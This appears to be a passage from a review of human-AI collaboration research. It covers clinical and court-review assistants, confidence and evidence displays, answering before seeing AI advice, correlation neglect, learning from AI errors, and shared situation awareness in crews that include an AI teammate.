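The studies have other limits. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The clinicians also looked at each case twice, so some of their improvement may have come from the second look. In the colorectal study, for example, 245 final decisions were right even though the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong. The largest gain, in the X-ray study, is based on only 288 decisions.

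### Reviewing court judgments

A study of American court cases is more encouraging. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment in favour of whoever brought the case. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff often have to find any errors themselves. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

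In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before the judgment.

The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to design an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant pages and extracts quotations or tables. The software then checks that these appear in the court files before the model writes a recommendation that cites them. A user can open the cited page to check, for instance, whether the last payment was on the date claimed.

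The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching through many pages. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the requirement about the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off. They may have gained both speed and accuracy because checking a quotation is often quicker than finding it.

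The evidence for synergy is weaker. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone scored about 88%, the assistant 93% and the two together 94%. The students caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for the students with the assistant because they did not answer first without it.

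The students also differed from court staff, who have more experience and less time. The students had up to ten minutes per case and used the assistant in only one session. Over several months, staff might learn where the assistant fails, or they might stop checking its citations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

### What each view can take from the results

When the AI is clearly better at a task, having a person review its answers has usually lowered average accuracy in experiments. On this point, the evidence strongly supports the view that reliability comes from better models. The results also suggest that better models help their users, since AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI was stronger than the person. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether a hospital should remove the human reviewer, because most compared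 average performance under controlled conditions. Average accuracy can hide rare but severe errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, and such tests don't cover faults that develop later.

The theory supports the human-factors view because it makes synergy depend on how the person and the AI resolve disagreements, so two equally accurate tools can produce teams that perform very differently. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) go further and list six elements that designers should consider together, including the social setting, the users' expertise and the way they interact with the AI. They drew the list from workshops and existing research, and did not test whether following it produces synergy. Design could explain some of the large differences between experiments, but so could the tasks or participants. The average result also counts against a common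 design, in which the AI gives a complete answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

This evidence is least useful to advocates of user involvement. Neither meta-analysis reports whether systems developed with users did better than those developed without them. The court assistant shows that a project with close user involvement can produce a useful tool, but the researchers didn't compare the assistant with one that engineers had built alone.

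### Experiments that would settle more

The obvious improvement is to test the AI alone on the same cases, which often costs little. Without that test, an experiment can show augmentation but not synergy. Experiments also need to be large. Suppose the true difference between the assistant alone and the students with it is one percentage point, roughly what the averages suggest. Researchers would need about 10,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they compared results on the same cases. The court study had 204 case reviews in each group, with seven requirements per review.

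Researchers should say beforehand why they expect synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) passes on the advice to look for a concrete source, such as information that only one party has. A doctor who can examine the patient has such a source, but one who sees only the same image as the tool may not. If participants also record their own predictions before seeing the AI's, researchers can calculate the best result possible from combining the two, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes. A team that falls far below that benchmark is wasting useful information. If it reaches the benchmark but still doesn't beat the AI, the participants' predictions added no useful information to the AI's. Some participants should skip the initial prediction so that researchers can check whether making one changes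 the result.

People also need time and feedback to learn where an AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked this learning, for example by not telling participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that gave such feedback. A better test would follow professionals working on real cases for months and weight errors by the harm they do.

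Researchers could compare the three views directly by randomly assigning workplaces to different versions of a tool, each developed on the same budget. One version might have a more accurate model, another a better way of handling disagreements, and a third changes that users had helped to choose. The researchers would then compare how often each workplace reached the right result, including after a deliberate fault or a change in the cases. The experiment would be expensive, but it would show which investment improved reliability the most.

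## Can people learn when to rely on an AI?

Whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone depends on how they settle their disagreements. Designers have tried to help people settle them well by showing the AI's confidence, explaining its advice, showing evidence, having people answer before they see the advice, and letting them learn from the AI's errors. Several of these measures raise people's scores, but following a usually accurate AI more often would do the same, so higher scores alone don't show that people have learned when to rely on it.

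A more informative test compares how often people follow correct advice with how often they follow incorrect advice. The difference between the two rates measures discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Score if the tool is right on 80 | Score if the tool is right on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 50% | 66 | 60 |
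| Display A | 80% | 60% | 72 | 60 |
| Display B | 75% | 35% | 73 | 70 |

Display A makes the user follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, but her discrimination stays at 20 points, while display B doubles it to 40. The two displays look almost equally good while the tool is right on 80 cases. If a fault lowers that to 50, display A no longer improves her accuracy, but display B still raises it by ten points. Readers can't distinguish the two displays from an experiment that reports only average accuracy with a good AI.

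### Showing the AI's confidence

Suppose a doctor and a tool are each right in 75% of cases. The tool reports 90% confidence on half the cases and 60% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. If the doctor does equally well on both halves, she can follow the tool on the first half and her own judgment on the second, and be right 82.5% of the time. This works only if the tool's confidence figures are accurate and vary from case to case, and she knows roughly how often she is right.

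In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested confidence displays on a fact-checking task. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

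Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the workers. To learn what help, if any, to give people on these hard sentences, the researchers showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups, which averaged 72 workers each.

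Workers who saw the verdict with its confidence figure did significantly worse than unassisted workers on the sentences that the AI got wrong. The figure didn't deter them from following the AI, even though the display described scores such as 65% as low. Workers who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but that difference could have been due to chance. The workers rated only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, so the figures varied too little to be much help in telling one sentence from another. A display that covered the full range of confidence might do better.

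Confidence scores are even harder to use when they come from different systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, while the other answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the players kept their answer. When teams did base a revision on confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the agents, so an answer given with 93% confidence by one agent could be less likely to be correct than an answer given with 87%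 confidence by another.

### Explaining the advice

In 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Explanations still have this effect now that language models can write them in fluent prose. An explanation should instead let people check the AI's reasoning and reject advice that rests on a mistake.

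In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly but did not help people spot wrong advice. The 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw an explanation, and some saw the two assessments behind the verdict, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The rates below come from the researchers' published percentages.

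| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points |
| Verdict and two assessments | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points |
| Verdict and two assessments, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

Adding an explanation to the verdict (display A in the worked example) raised both rates by about four points and barely changed discrimination. The researchers suggest that buyers learned from the explanations how the AI had reached its verdict but got no new evidence about the car. They also cite earlier work in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large mistakes, because they focused on the model and overlooked the case.

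People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI agents' explanations and checked which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Answers were more likely to be right when the explanation showed understanding of the question or coherent reasoning. Players relied more on surface features, such as quotations and words that also appeared in the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation was grounded in evidence, was among the six best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. When explanations cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations experimentally, so the better ones may have come with easier questions.

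### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The most successful display in the fact-checking study showed workers only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its verdict, reasoning or confidence. On hard sentences that the AI had judged correctly, these workers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. On hard sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only display Jain and colleagues tried that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

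On the measure used above, the gap between how often workers agreed with right verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones grew from 33 to 43 points. The workers never saw those verdicts, so they can't have become better at judging the AI. The evidence made them better at judging the sentences, which is just as useful. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but also led to some of the worst overreliance where it was wrong.

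The researchers then had the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and had several workers with evidence vote on each of the rest. Together, the AI and the workers were right on 91.3% of all the sentences, 3.6 percentage points more than the AI alone.

The advantage of showing evidence did not last. In a later round, after more practice, the workers' unassisted accuracy across the whole set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate. If a team tests a display on beginners and then leaves it in place, the display may hinder those users as they gain experience.

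Evidence is also more useful for some tasks than others. A fact-checker can read a quotation, and the court assistant's users could open the page it cited. A doctor listening to a heart sound has no such document to check. A tool could mark the half-second where it detected a murmur so that she could replay it, but she would still have to recognise what she hears.

### Making people answer first

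Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The usual method is to ask for their own answer first. A doctor who has already classified a heart sound can compare her reasons with the tool's, and should notice conflicts more easily. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but required more effort from users. Cognitive forcing became a common recommendation for medical AI.

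The experiment with the failing heart-sound AI tested that recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues recruited 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Half saw the AI's advice before they classified each recording as normal or abnormal. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The participants then worked through four blocks of ten recordings, in which the AI was right on nine, six, five and none.

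In the first block, participants scored 81%, which was lower than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. By the last block, their score had fallen to 58%. From the second block onwards they did better than the AI, so they caught some of its errors. But they did worse than the unaided answers of the group that answered first, and those answers did not get significantly less accurate during the experiment. The AI was now leading people to get questions wrong that they could have answered correctly without it.

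Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own classifications fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, although those answers were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

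Answering before seeing the advice did not help overall. In the last block, participants who had answered first scored 52%, while those who had seen the advice first scored 65%. This is weak evidence that making people answer first does harm. The two groups' scores changed significantly differently across the four blocks, but with 24 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the gap in the last block runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against. Still, a large benefit in that block looks unlikely.

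The design of the last block may explain part of the gap. The AI was wrong about every recording, and there were only two possible answers, so the AI's answer contradicted every right first answer and matched every wrong one. Seeing it could therefore lead participants to change a right answer but gave them no reason to change a wrong one.

In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatch. The blocks always came in the same order. Participants worked in a quiet room with headphones and no patient to examine, and the procedure had no step in which they learned the right answer. A real fault might be subtler than a fall to zero, and it would be harder to notice in a busy surgery.

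### The same choice in a diagnosis trial

A second medical experiment also varied whether the physician or the AI went first, and found much better results for AI assistance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. They built the assistant by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. It made its own assessment, listed where this agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

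Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The baseline was the second group's score of 75% before they saw the AI, when they could use only conventional resources such as medical databases and Google. Some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

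The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, and this difference was statistically significant.

The two experiments' results on who should go first differ less than they seem to. Answering before seeing the AI didn't produce better results overall in either experiment, and where a difference appeared, it favoured seeing the AI first. The results do differ on whether the AI helped, probably mainly because of its accuracy. In the diagnosis trial, the AI alone outscored unaided physicians, so almost anything that moved them towards its answers would raise their scores. The heart-sound experiment also tested what happens when following the AI is a mistake. The diagnosis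 trial didn't measure discrimination, but its results hint at the risk. Among the physicians who went first, scores on the actionable parts rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

The advice also differed in how easily doctors could check it. A doctor told only that a sound is "abnormal" can check nothing except the sound itself, whereas a doctor given a list of diagnoses, with the findings for and against each one, can compare it with the patient's record. One physician noticed that the assistant had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 had not improved significantly, and Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned workflow for the difference. That is plausible, but the physicians in the new trial also had more experience with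 generative AI, as only 8% had never tried it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied from them despite instructions to disregard their input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Such copying makes the AI's list much less useful as a second opinion. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer from the AI until it has produced its own.

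### Counting the same evidence twice

When a person and an AI agree, how reassuring that should be depends on where their opinions come from. Suppose a patient has an even chance of heart disease before the doctor examines him. She hears a murmur that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, but his history is five times as common in people without it. If these two signs are independent, the odds of disease are 3 to 5, a probability of about 38%, so she decides that he is probably healthy.

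The tool analyses the recording and reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease. If she treats this as new evidence, her odds become 9 to 5, or 64%, and she changes her mind. But the tool has only detected the murmur she had already heard, so the chance of disease is still 38%. Researchers use the term correlation neglect for treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. An accurate confidence display wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the tool's odds were correct for the evidence it had.

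*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when double counting the information a person shares with an AI does harm. The model measures how much of the AI's information the person already has, from none to all. When there is little overlap, even someone who ignores the overlap gains from the AI. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI leaves that person worse off than having no AI, and the best policy is to withhold its advice. A strong enough AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. An employer could therefore give its staff an AI that is right more often than not and still lower their accuracy.

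*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) divides the accuracy that people lose, compared with an ideal decision-maker, into two parts, one from misjudging how much the AI's information overlaps with their own and one from giving the AI too little weight. Developers can reduce the overlap by training the AI to supply what its users lack, but correcting undertrust requires people to calibrate their trust better. The doctor in the example needed to know what information the tool had used, which general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, doesn't provide. This could help explain why such advice works so unevenly.

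Experiments suggest that people give too much weight to agreement between an AI's assessments. In the used-car study, the researchers chose the cars so that the AI's verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph-based and specification-based assessments agreed, so agreement carried no information about whether the verdict was right. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them still made participants more likely to follow right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them changed almost nothing. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Outside the laboratory, agreement often does make an answer more likely to be right, so participants may have relied on a sensible habit that didn't help in this study.

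The trivia players had similar trouble when an AI repeated their mistake. They usually adopted a correct answer when an AI offered one. But if their first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs gave the same answer, they failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

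People and AI can make the same mistakes even without seeing each other's answers. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some of them, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference might reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically significant and might be chance. The 38.8% can't be overreliance, because those doctors had not seen the AI's suggestion. They and the AI made the same mistake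 working from the same conversation, and a doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be misled in those cases. The paper lists the tool's maker among its authors' affiliations, so an independent replication would be welcome.

### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Most of these experiments give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that this has made the field too pessimistic. In the typical study it re-analysed, a participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice trials. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on the right answers in any condition. Of those 10, only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time, and none assigned feedback at random.

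Feedback seemed to matter most when combined with explanations. On the scale used in the meta-analyses, people with explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. People with both scored 0.30 above it, although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people use explanations to learn what to look for and feedback to check whether it matters. A doctor might notice that background noise often comes up in the tool's explanations, and then learn from the results that the tool gets those recordings wrong.

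The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, for instance by using easier tasks.

The trivia tournaments show learning as it happens more clearly, because the players saw which AIs answered and whether they were right. When two AIs disagreed and one was correct, teams picked the correct one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% of the time by the end. Blindly accepting more AI answers would not help teams choose between two AIs, so this gain means they got better at telling which one was right. The rounds covered different themes, so some of the gain may come from the questions.

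The same players found it harder to decide in advance when an AI should act alone. In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could "mute" an AI for the rest of a game, and eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But although the players were experts and got quick feedback, they made only 9% of their muting decisions at the best moment. In 73% of cases the team waited too long, and in 18% it muted the AI too early, usually by a wide margin.

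People can see an AI's errors and still misjudge how much to rely on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents for a correct diagram. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the AI had kept up the same success rates, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants' trust had what Lee and See call poor resolution, since their bids fell by only 6 cents when the AI's value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI and may have been cautious, which could explain why the bids were low but doesn't explain so well why they differed so little.

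The researchers had also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Today's AI often fails at things that people find simple, and such failures should make it seem unpredictable. But average bids were 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This should reassure developers who fear that one silly error will drive users away. It is weak evidence about discrimination, because an average bid can't show whether participants had learned to avoid the kind of diagram that the AI got wrong.

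People can even learn an AI's bias by using it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people used an AI to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants' reliance became better calibrated over time with the balanced version, but the unbalanced version disrupted this calibration. It also compounded people's existing tendency to overlook how rare a disease is.

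Training could give people some of this knowledge before they start. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI were more likely to do better together after people had learned about the strengths and weaknesses of each. In training, an instructor can also choose the cases, which isn't possible at work. Suppose a doctor uses a tool for ten patients a week, 50 weeks a year, and it is wrong 5% of the time. It will make about 25 errors a year. If she wants to know how well it works for each of five groups of patients, she will have about five errors per group to learn from, and fewer if she doesn't find out about all of them.

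A doctor who uses an AI tool to detect heart murmurs usually won't find out whether it was right. If she orders a scan only when she or the tool suspects a murmur, she will discover the false alarms but not most of the murmurs they both missed. She could reasonably conclude that the tool is oversensitive even if its main weakness is missing murmurs. An update may then replace the tool before she has learned much about it. Regular practice on recordings with known answers, including some the tool recently got wrong, would fill some of these gaps and should cost a surgery little once somebody has collected the recordings.

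### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would randomly assign professionals to learn the right answer immediately, after a realistic delay, or never. Within each group, half would see the AI's verdict and half only evidence. Participants would use the AI for months, and the researchers would measure discrimination at intervals on new cases, since people can memorise old ones.

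The AI's accuracy should also change during the experiment, once through a gradual fault and once through an update that raises its overall accuracy but introduces new errors. People who have only become more willing to follow advice will then do badly, like the user of display A, while people who have learned to judge it will not. The researchers should vary the order of the changes and leave out other signs of malfunction, so they can tell what participants responded to.

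The main obstacle to testing whether people can learn this is the size of the study required. Suppose people follow half of an AI's wrong advice, and good training would reduce this to 40%. Researchers need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each participant makes many of them. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each group needs about 7,700 cases. Nobody should plant wrong advice in the care of real patients to speed this up, but researchers could add past cases with known outcomes to doctors' training sessions and include as many of the AI's errors as they need.

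If people got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice with immediate feedback but not with delayed feedback, employers would have good reason to pay for practice sessions, because people would not learn this skill from ordinary work. If no group improved, more training would be a poor use of money. A hospital would then do better to monitor the tool centrally than to count on doctors to notice when it fails.

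## Can a person and an AI share an understanding of the situation?

A crew that works with an AI for hours has to keep up with a changing situation, unlike someone judging one fixed case at a time. If a crew member and the AI understand the situation differently, their actions can clash even if each acts sensibly.

### Three levels of awareness and three roles

Suppose a remotely piloted aircraft photographs bridges after a flood. A pilot flies it, a sensor operator runs the camera, and an AI planner chooses the route. When the headwind picks up, the pilot notices that the aircraft is covering the ground more slowly. This is perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. She then realises that the aircraft is using more fuel per mile (comprehension, the second level) and works out that it won't reach the last bridge (projection, the third). She can fail at any level,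 for instance by reading the speed correctly without seeing what it means for the fuel.

The sensor operator interprets the same wind differently. He sees that his pictures are blurred and expects to need a faster shutter. Endsley therefore defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own job requires. If the sensor operator hears about a change of target and the pilot doesn't, the team lacks team situation awareness, even though one member knows about the change. Shared situation awareness covers only the facts that members need in common.

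| Fact | Pilot | Sensor operator | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine temperature | Needs it | | |
| Shutter speed | | Needs it | |
| Deadline for each photograph | | | Needs it |
| Fuel left | Needs it | | Needs it |
| Which bridge is next | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Height the camera needs there | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Whether the last picture is usable | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |

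The whole team needs to share only the last three facts. Showing everyone all the information would make those facts hard to find, so the National Academies committee recommends a separate display for each role, with a way to view a teammate's display.

Sharing an understanding of the situation is harder with an AI because it gets its information from different sources than the person does. The planner might take the wind from a forecast while the pilot reads it from her instruments. Both would be working correctly, but they would still reach different conclusions about the last bridge.

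### How researchers measure awareness

In 1988 Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions about all three levels of situation awareness. They compare the answers with the simulator's record and, if several people answered the same questions, with one another. Here are invented answers from one freeze.

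| Question | Simulator's record | Pilot | Sensor operator | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bridge is next? | Bridge 7 | Bridge 7 | Bridge 4 | Bridge 7 |
| What height does the camera need there? | 300 m | 300 m | 300 m | 500 m |
| Will the fuel last to the final bridge? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only answer that all three share is wrong. A researcher who measured agreement alone would count it as the team's best.

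Researchers can read the planner's answers from its stored plan. A language model can answer in words, but those words may not match the information it acts on, so researchers would also need to watch what it does.

The committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, though that count leaves out studies that found no link. SAGAT is also limited in practice because it tests memory, and a pilot who can't recall the fuel level may know exactly where to look it up. Researchers must also decide beforehand which facts matter.

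Another approach is to surprise the team and record whether it copes. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) call these surprises roadblocks. A new target may appear in the middle of a mission, for example. In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) also recorded who told whom about the roadblock. They define team awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event.

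Judging a team by how it handles a surprise is closer to what an employer cares about, but a team can understand a problem perfectly and still fail because it flies the aircraft badly. A team may also not notice the surprise. In one of Cooke's experiments, the researchers cut communication between team members who were using text chat, and the members mostly didn't notice because they were used to waiting for replies.

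Asking people whether they feel they understand one another is easier than comparing their mental models, but much less informative. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency response. Members' impressions of how well their team thought together did not predict its performance. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, believing that a teammate was an AI changed these impressions but had no significant effect on how similar the participants' mental models were.

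### What each has to know about the other

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* divides the awareness a team must share into awareness of the task, the AI and the teamwork. Awareness of the AI means that a pilot working with an AI planner knows what the planner is doing, what information it has, how well it performs in conditions like today's and what it will do next. Awareness of the teamwork includes knowing who is responsible for what, which the team has to track from minute to minute if tasks can pass back and forth during a mission.

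The planner needs information about the pilot too. If air traffic control has told her to stay south of the river and the planner doesn't have that instruction, it will keep proposing routes she can't fly. It also needs some record of its own limits, so that it can warn her that its map is a day old. The committee calls this self-awareness and adds that the term implies no consciousness.

*Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* describes earlier work on designing for the exchange of information between people and AI. The obstacles it lists include language limits and the difficulty of capturing a natural rhythm of offering and requesting information.

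There is little evidence that an AI performs better when it knows the state of its human teammate, and in 2022 the committee still listed this as an open question. It seems sensible to start by giving the AI facts that are certain and easy to collect, such as the pilot's instructions and whether she has opened the planner's last message.

### Showing what the AI is doing, why, and what it expects

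In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which applies Endsley's levels to the person's awareness of the AI. The planner might show the following:

| Level | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | Bridge 7 next, then bridge 4 |
| 2 | Reasoning | Bridge 7 first, because cloud will cover it within 20 minutes |
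| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | Five of the six bridges, with a 30% chance of running short of fuel before the fifth |

With level 1 alone, the pilot can follow the plan but has little basis for judging it. With level 2, she can reject the plan if she sees the cloud moving away. With level 3, she can decide whether to drop a bridge now, while she still has a choice. The display keeps running as the situation changes, unlike an explanation of a single recommendation.

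*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels by adding them one at a time across three displays. Every participant used all three displays to direct several unmanned vehicles, and an AI recommended a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The National Academies committee reports the changes in how often participants accepted the AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

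| Information added | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | up 11% | up 12% |
| Projections and uncertainty | up 2% | up 14% |

If these figures are percentage points, discrimination rose by 23 points when the display included the AI's reasoning and by another 16 when it added projections and uncertainty. The explanations in the used-car study barely changed discrimination. The operators may have done better because they could check the AI's reasoning against what they knew about the mission. Participants also reported more trust as the display showed more information, and their workload did not rise. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency improved performance "without additional costs".

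The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested the third level only on top of the other two, so their results don't show whether projections would help without the reasoning. They also measured performance, trust and workload, so it is unclear whether participants were more aware of the situation or simply had better information about each plan.

Other experiments that the committee reviewed had mostly consistent results for performance, but not for trust or workload. Adding predictions to the display improved awareness, performance and trust in one series of studies. Adding information about uncertainty improved performance in another experiment without raising trust. In a third, it improved trust and helped people take over from the system, but increased their workload. Too much information sometimes did harm, depending on the operator's personality. The studies also displayed quite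 different information under the name of transparency, so it is hard to say which items are worth displaying.

Researchers disagree about when to show users this information. Some want it on screen during the work, because what users learned in training will go out of date as the AI keeps learning. Others reply that people in a demanding military operation have no attention to spare for reviewing an AI, and should get the information in briefings and debriefings. The right time probably depends on the information. The pilot can learn in a briefing that the planner handles mountains badly, but she needs to know during the flight if it loses its weather data.

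### A synthetic pilot joins the crew

In Cooke's experiments, the AI was a full member of a three-member team that flew a simulated aircraft to photograph 11 or 12 targets in a mission of up to 40 minutes. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. They communicated only by text chat.

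The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot on a computer model of human cognition. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still had trouble with the many ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave participants templates for writing to it.

Thirty teams flew five missions each. Ten had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

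| Average score | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

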